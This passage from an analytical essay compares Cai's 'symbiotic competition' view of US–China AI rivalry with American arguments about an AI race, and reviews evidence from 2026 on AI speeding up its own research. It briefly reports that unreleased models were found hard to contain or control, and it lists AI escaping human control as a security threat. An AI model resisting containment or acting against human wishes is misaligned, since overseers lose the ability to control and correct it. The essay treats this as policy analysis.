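Cai calls the resulting relationship "symbiotic competition". The two countries still compete hard, but within a system of supply chains, risks and technical communities that both need, and neither can destroy that system without harming itself. She notes that *The Economist* had earlier used the phrase in a review of a book by the historian Niall Ferguson to describe financial relations between China and the United States.

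Symbiotic competition describes the current situation, while the managed contest of *Triadic Contest* is a policy for keeping it from getting worse. The policy would limit rivalry through minimal coordination, partly compatible technical systems and shared rules for reducing risk. Without such management, Cai expects AI to become a "structural fault line". Separate chips and cloud services would lead to incompatible rules, which would make it harder to cooperate on safety. The race could eventually reward the most reckless country.

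This changes her argument more than she acknowledges. In the 2025 paper, the restraints come mainly from how AI is built and traded. If governments now have to create limits deliberately, those structural restraints are not enough on their own. The later position is easier to defend and closer to Allison's view that good policy can prevent a likely war.

### Guardrails without inspectors

Cai's practical proposals are spread over several texts. In *Triadic Contest* she asks for an emergency line between militaries that rely on AI, which she calls an "algorithmic red phone". She also wants a global registry of high-risk research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Her May 2026 column adds incident reporting and early warning, under three principles:

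- **Reciprocity:** neither country should write the standards and then inspect the other.
- **Boundaries:** talks should deal with serious risks, such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command, and should not turn all civilian AI or scientific exchange into a security matter.
- **Openness:** other countries, especially poorer ones, should help make the rules through the United Nations and similar bodies.

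Cai deliberately modelled the red phone on a Cold War precedent. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that comparisons with nuclear technology exaggerate how alike the technologies are and reduce a world of many actors to a contest between two. Cai mostly avoids the first mistake. She told Wu that nuclear weapons concentrate destructive power in a single system, whereas AI spreads decisions across many people and machines. The second warning applies to the red phone because a line between two capitals cannot restrain a third country, though it would let each government quickly deny responsibility for someone else's attack. Cai had already studied how other states influence the military balance before she proposed the line. Cai and Zhang (2025), in *Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI*, examine how such states gain room to act independently, depending on their technical abilities and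 the strategic position they choose.

Qi is more specific about the hotline, which he would use only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. The two sides would exchange a few facts, including the time, the sector affected, how confident they were about who caused the incident, and what they had done to contain it. This narrow task suits a fast-moving crisis better than a general promise to talk, but each side would still have to believe what the other reports.

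Verification is the largest gap in Cai's proposals. In the 2025 paper she writes that the world needs new ways to verify AI capabilities because models are so opaque. But in her May 2026 column she rejects "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters" and refuses to treat one country's test results as an international standard. Her reasons are understandable, since an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the model. But without inspection, an AGI registry would contain only what laboratories chose to declare, and those with more to hide would have more reason to omit information.

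There may be room for a compromise. Cai does not exclude inspections of chips or data centres, which are easier to count than algorithms. The two countries could also run agreed tests on a model without handing over its weights. Either method would give only partial assurance, because the same data centre can serve hospitals and the army, and a government could submit one model for testing and use another. Cai supports common testing methods but does not explain how either side would know that it had tested the right system.

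Trust is harder to build if each side judges itself by its intentions. *Triadic Contest* describes American military AI through a programme to deploy large numbers of autonomous systems, and warns that such moves could increase the risk of escalation. It describes the Chinese side largely through official statements about defence, restraint and human oversight. Yet Cai's 2025 paper mentions Chinese drone swarms that can identify and strike targets autonomously. Qi is also more direct, noting that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces and that AI is central to China's plan for a world-class military by mid-century.

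### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions, so the dispute over technology was part of the safety talks from the start. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the most dangerous case, but neither country can easily check whether the other complies. As Qi points out, AI can also influence a nuclear decision at many points before a person makes it, for example by supplying a false warning.

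Xi met Donald Trump in May 2026, the same month Cai's column on guardrails appeared, and they reached a broader agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington that September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

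| Cai's proposal | What the two governments have announced |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 |
| Incident reporting | Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 |
| Emergency line between militaries | Faster work on military crisis communications, September 2026 |
| Common methods for testing models | A dialogue on risks and benefits, but no common method |
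| AGI registry | None |

The September agreement resembles Cai's less demanding proposals, which require neither country to open its models to the other, but it leaves the details unsettled. The passages from both governments' announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House as saying that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

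## How her view compares with American writing on an AI arms race

The September agreement gave Washington and Beijing a channel for talking about AI accidents, but it did not settle what they are competing for. American writers often call the competition an "AI arms race", a phrase with three different meanings:

- **A military build-up:** each country acquires AI-enabled weapons because the other is doing so.
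- **A race to a decisive level of capability:** the first country to build a powerful enough system gains an advantage that nobody can undo.
- **Economic competition:** countries compete for markets, productivity and control of technical standards, with no finishing line.

Evidence for one meaning of "arms race" is often not evidence for another. A large drone order is a sign of a military build-up, but the government that placed it may not believe the race has a finish line.

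Cai accepts the term "arms race" in its military sense. She and Zhang put it in the title of their 2024 article and warned of a "new AI arms competition model". In the 2025 paper Cai adds that AI makes such a race easier to join, because software spreads without heavy industry or long development programmes. She also uses "arms race" there, in quotation marks, as a metaphor for economic competition over models and datasets. In *Triadic Contest* she calls the battle over AI "not just a technological arms race" but a test of restraint, which concedes that it is partly a race. She resists the idea of a race to a decisive capability, and told Guancha.cn that AI competition is not a single contest that one side wins once and for all.

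### Winning the race

In the same interview, Cai said that Americans argue only about how to compete with China, where the limits lie and what sacrifices are worth making, not about whether to compete. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018 and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired, made an influential case for competing. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade.

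The commissioners' best argument is that people cannot react fast enough to AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles, so a country that refuses to use AI in its defence may be unable to defend itself. They added that advances in AI build on themselves and so favour whoever moves first. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and to raise civilian funding for AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The speed of these attacks is a convincing reason to have good AI, but it does not follow that a country must have the best AI in the world, or that coming second would be fatal.

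The commissioners were also more cautious than some who later used the word "race". They said the contest was unlike the race to the moon, and they wanted Washington to discuss with its rivals how AI affects crises. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same NSCAI report, proposed regular high-level talks with China on new technologies, with climate change and disaster relief as possible areas of cooperation. Cai recommended similar subjects in comments to Guancha.cn five years later.

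The Trump administration compared AI with the space race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. After unveiling it, Trump said that America had started the AI race and "is going to win it", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. But the plan's idea of winning is largely economic. *Winning the Race* says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so it promotes exports and open-weight models. A country can build the largest ecosystem and later lose it, so a race with a finishing line is a poor image for that goal. Cai also thinks that states compete over whose technology spreads furthest.

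In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. That lead might then become lasting, because AI systems can help build better ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he also argued that slowing authoritarian states down would improve safety by giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

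Cai fears that competition will reward the most reckless country. Amodei's safety argument is a serious challenge to her view: a leader that is far enough ahead can take the time to be careful. But the leader has to use its lead for that purpose, and several American companies are also competing with one another, so a lead over China gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is close behind.

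Cai advises Beijing to rely less on foreign technology and help write global standards, which looks much like the commission's advice to Washington. She presents this as a way to compete within a shared system, but an American official could reasonably read it as a plan to win.

### Cai's quotations from the commission

In the 2025 paper, Cai quotes the commission twice in quick succession, first to show that Washington sees AI as a race and then to show that it cannot leave the economy it shares with its competitors. Both quotations are genuine, but her Chinese translation changes some of their meaning.

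In the passage on competition, the commissioners wrote that the race to develop and deploy AI was intensifying a technology competition, which "underpins a wider strategic competition". In Cai's shorter version, the race directly intensifies strategic competition. She departs further from a later sentence, in which NSCAI said America had to adjust its approach to innovation "to account for the centrality" of the AI competition to the rivalry with China. In her version, the adjustment is meant to *preserve* (*weihu*) that central place. The commissioners were recognizing that the AI competition was central to the rivalry, but her wording makes them sound as if they wanted to keep it there. They did want to win, so the passage still supports her main point.

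In the passage on interdependence, the commissioners wrote that the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting all trade in technology. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quoted the same sentence when the report came out and also took it as advice against a complete break. Cai includes the recommendation that follows, for "targeted disentanglement" in important sectors. She translates "disentanglement" as *tuogou*, the usual Chinese word for decoupling, and uses the same word for the complete break that the commission opposed. Her readers can still tell the two apart because she calls the break "complete" and the disentanglement "targeted".

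The passage is weak evidence of a lasting symbiosis, because the harm from a sudden break is a reason to cut ties slowly, and that harm would shrink as each country found other suppliers.

Cai is less accurate when she cites the NSCAI report for the view that the United States might lose its lead "within several years". The commission said China could overtake the United States within a decade if current trends did not change. The shorter period makes American fear look more urgent, which helps her argument that each side feels it is running out of time.

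### Deterring a rival from trying to win

Other American writers accept that the race is real but worry about what the competitors will do to each other before anyone wins. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe five dangers in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to respond. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, through the economy and the armed forces. It might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own against human wishes. Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause instability, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, even if it is mistaken.

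Mitre and Predd need to show only that governments could come to believe AGI is near. Cai borrows this RAND argument for her account of first strikes. Two more of the five problems, weapons in the hands of non-experts and AI that escapes control, are among the shared dangers she thinks will push the rivals to cooperate. She says less about the wonder weapon, which would weaken the economic restraints her argument relies on.

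Four years after the commission's report, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They argued that no great power would wait while a rival built it. A threatened state would spy on the project and quietly sabotage it, then attack its cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Since every government can expect this, none should try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

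This form of deterrence has an advantage over Cai's guardrails because it relies on each side's ability to do damage rather than on trust in the other's reports. But each side must still be able to see what the other is doing, so Cai's point about the opacity of AI is a strong objection. Satellites can find a data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing the next model. A government that cannot tell when its rival is close to success may attack too early, which would cause the instability that Mitre and Predd describe.

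Cai's proposals also conflict with the threat that Schmidt and his co-authors want governments to make. She told Guancha.cn that the two countries could discuss a rule against using AI to attack power grids, hospitals and nuclear facilities. A government that accepted the rule would give up one of the steps on Schmidt's ladder of escalation, at least when AI carried out the attack. She relies on the harm that conflict would do to both economies, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors want governments to threaten harm deliberately. Her approach is safer in ordinary times, but theirs is aimed at a government that has already decided that winning the AI race is worth the economic cost.

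### Doubts about the word "race"

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, accepts that AI is central to the competition between China and the United States, but he thinks most comparisons wrongly concentrate on who invents the best systems and neglect "diffusion capacity", a country's ability to spread a technology through its whole economy. As evidence, he cites the rise of Britain with steam power and cotton machinery, and of the United States with electricity, chemicals and machine tools. New technology allowed each to sustain faster growth than its rivals, and they later turned that growth into military and political influence. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to become the leading power through semiconductors and consumer electronics, but it did not.

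Cai comes very close to this view. She told Wu that the competition is about "who can most effectively weave these technologies into society". But she and Ding disagree about which country is doing this better. Cai thinks China excels at spreading technology across its large market, and notes that it has more than 4.8 million 5G base stations, about 60 percent of the world's total. Ding, speaking when the Chinese company Baidu was still trying to catch up with the first ChatGPT, put China far behind. He pointed to its slow adoption of cloud computing and even of office computers, especially away from the coast and the largest cities.

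Progress since then has made Ding's comparison of Chinese and American models out of date, but his point about adoption still holds. Base stations let a factory connect its machines, but counting them doesn't measure how well the factory uses AI. Cai partly agreed in August 2026, when she told Guancha.cn that having many applications is not the same as having many good ones, and that hospitals, banks and industry still need AI they can rely on. Productivity figures for ordinary Chinese and American firms would be a better test than the number of base stations or models.

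Ding also sees room for cooperation between rivals. Chinese representatives have led an international working group on standards for controlling automated systems. He says that during the Cold War, Washington looked for ways to share knowledge with Moscow about permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without approval. This example supports Cai's claim that safety technology can reassure an opponent, since a lock makes an accidental or unauthorized launch less likely without making the weapon more destructive.

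Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, went further in the title of his January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Myth of the AI Race*. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of large language models, argued that year that Chinese and American models will stay close and the lead may change hands repeatedly, according to Cai's summary for Guancha.cn. He warned that if Washington keeps paying for brief leads that competitors soon erase, it will get an arms race with high costs, low profits and high risks. He would redirect part of the effort to international work on medicine and science.

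Cai agreed with Marcus that nobody wins this contest permanently, and she wanted to keep room for cooperation on shared dangers. But she argued that cooperation could not replace competition, because chips are scarce and AI has military uses. She also pointed out, correctly, that Marcus does not speak for the American government or the industry, though this has no bearing on whether he is right.

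Her reply places her closer to those who want to win the race than her talk of symbiosis suggests. She would have governments care less about a short lead in models and more about lasting innovation and the strength of a whole ecosystem, but they would still be competing. Trump's Action Plan sets the same goal for the United States.

### Can a lead become decisive?

Cai and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a lead in AI can last long enough, or grow large enough, to settle the contest. A lead would be decisive if the leading country could stop others from catching up, or defeat them before they did.

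In the 2025 paper, Cai compares the growth of a lead in AI to compound interest and writes that the gap between states can change in kind within a short time. She also argues that open-source development weakens any monopoly. The NSCAI commissioners likewise expected first movers to benefit, yet they wrote in the *Draft Final Report* (2021) that AI tools were "diffusing broadly and rapidly". These claims are compatible, but whether a lead lasts depends on whether it grows faster than the technology spreads, and neither Cai nor the commission estimates that.

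Faster research can lengthen a lead or shorten the time it lasts, depending on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one when AI doubles the speed of its research. If the Chinese laboratory continues at the old pace, after a year the American lead will have grown from six months of old-pace progress to eighteen. If both laboratories double their speed, the lead will still be six months of old-pace progress, but the Chinese laboratory will be able to cover that distance in three months.

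There is now good evidence that research has sped up in leading American laboratories. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research, which is the mechanism Amodei described.

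METR also studied OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. A model's usefulness does not rise in exact proportion to how well it predicts code, so OpenAI's models are not necessarily improving seven times faster in practice. But the result makes it hard to argue that followers will catch up because progress at the frontier is levelling off.

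Google DeepMind's experience was less clear. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The effect may differ between companies, or it may have grown quickly during the autumn.

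None of these figures covers a Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot can also use AI, including their own models, to do research. But they have fewer chips for running many research agents and experiments at once, so the method may help them less. The measured American advantage in computing power could then matter more than it has so far. This is the best reason to think that Cai underestimates how far a lead could grow.

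Secrecy could also slow the spread of AI. Followers catch up by reading papers, hiring experienced staff, studying open models and practising distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. They cannot distil a model that its makers keep private. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If that becomes normal, Beijing and Washington will learn less and less about the real gap by comparing public models, and Cai's shift from scarcity to diffusion could reverse for the most capable systems.

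However, Anthropic's treatment of METR's evidence gives Cai some support. The company redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Knowledge that a competitor could use after reading a report could also leak through a departing employee or a hacked computer, so it is not a secure basis for a permanent monopoly.

A lead in AI also helps a country only if it can use the systems. According to Axios, internal tests had found the unreleased models hard to contain or control, and many employees no longer believed that their companies could release them safely. A government that cannot rely on a system to follow instructions would take a great risk by using it in a war. Even a reliable model takes time to adopt. The commissioners called trying to employ AI "a slog even after the science is settled", because organizations have to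 prepare their data, replace old equipment and change their habits. Ding's argument about diffusion is persuasive here, because better research does not quickly produce a stronger economy or army.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, since a developer can run the attacking model on its own computers without waiting for factories or armies to adopt it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and withheld the methods, so for a time one government had early knowledge of weaknesses in systems that other countries use. But the two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third developer could do the same. They also saw no immediate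 threat to the public, and newer encryption standards were already available.

The evidence of late 2026 therefore supports Amodei's view that AI can speed up its own development, and it makes a growing American lead more likely than Cai allows. It gives much less support to the idea that such a lead would let Washington coerce a nuclear-armed China that can still retaliate.

The most useful further evidence would be how long Chinese laboratories take to match an American laboratory's first success at a difficult task, including any success it keeps secret. If that delay grew over several generations of models while American laboratories relied more on AI researchers, it would support Amodei's argument. A model that could reliably disable an opponent's nuclear forces or command systems before the opponent could repair them would support it even more, because a lead of a few months might then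 be decisive.

Cai's view would gain support if Chinese laboratories showed a similar acceleration with far fewer chips, or matched unreleased American models within a few months. It would also gain support if AI found weaknesses and defenders regularly repaired them before anyone exploited them. Outsiders would need access to laboratories in both countries to measure most of this, and METR's assessment covers only one company.
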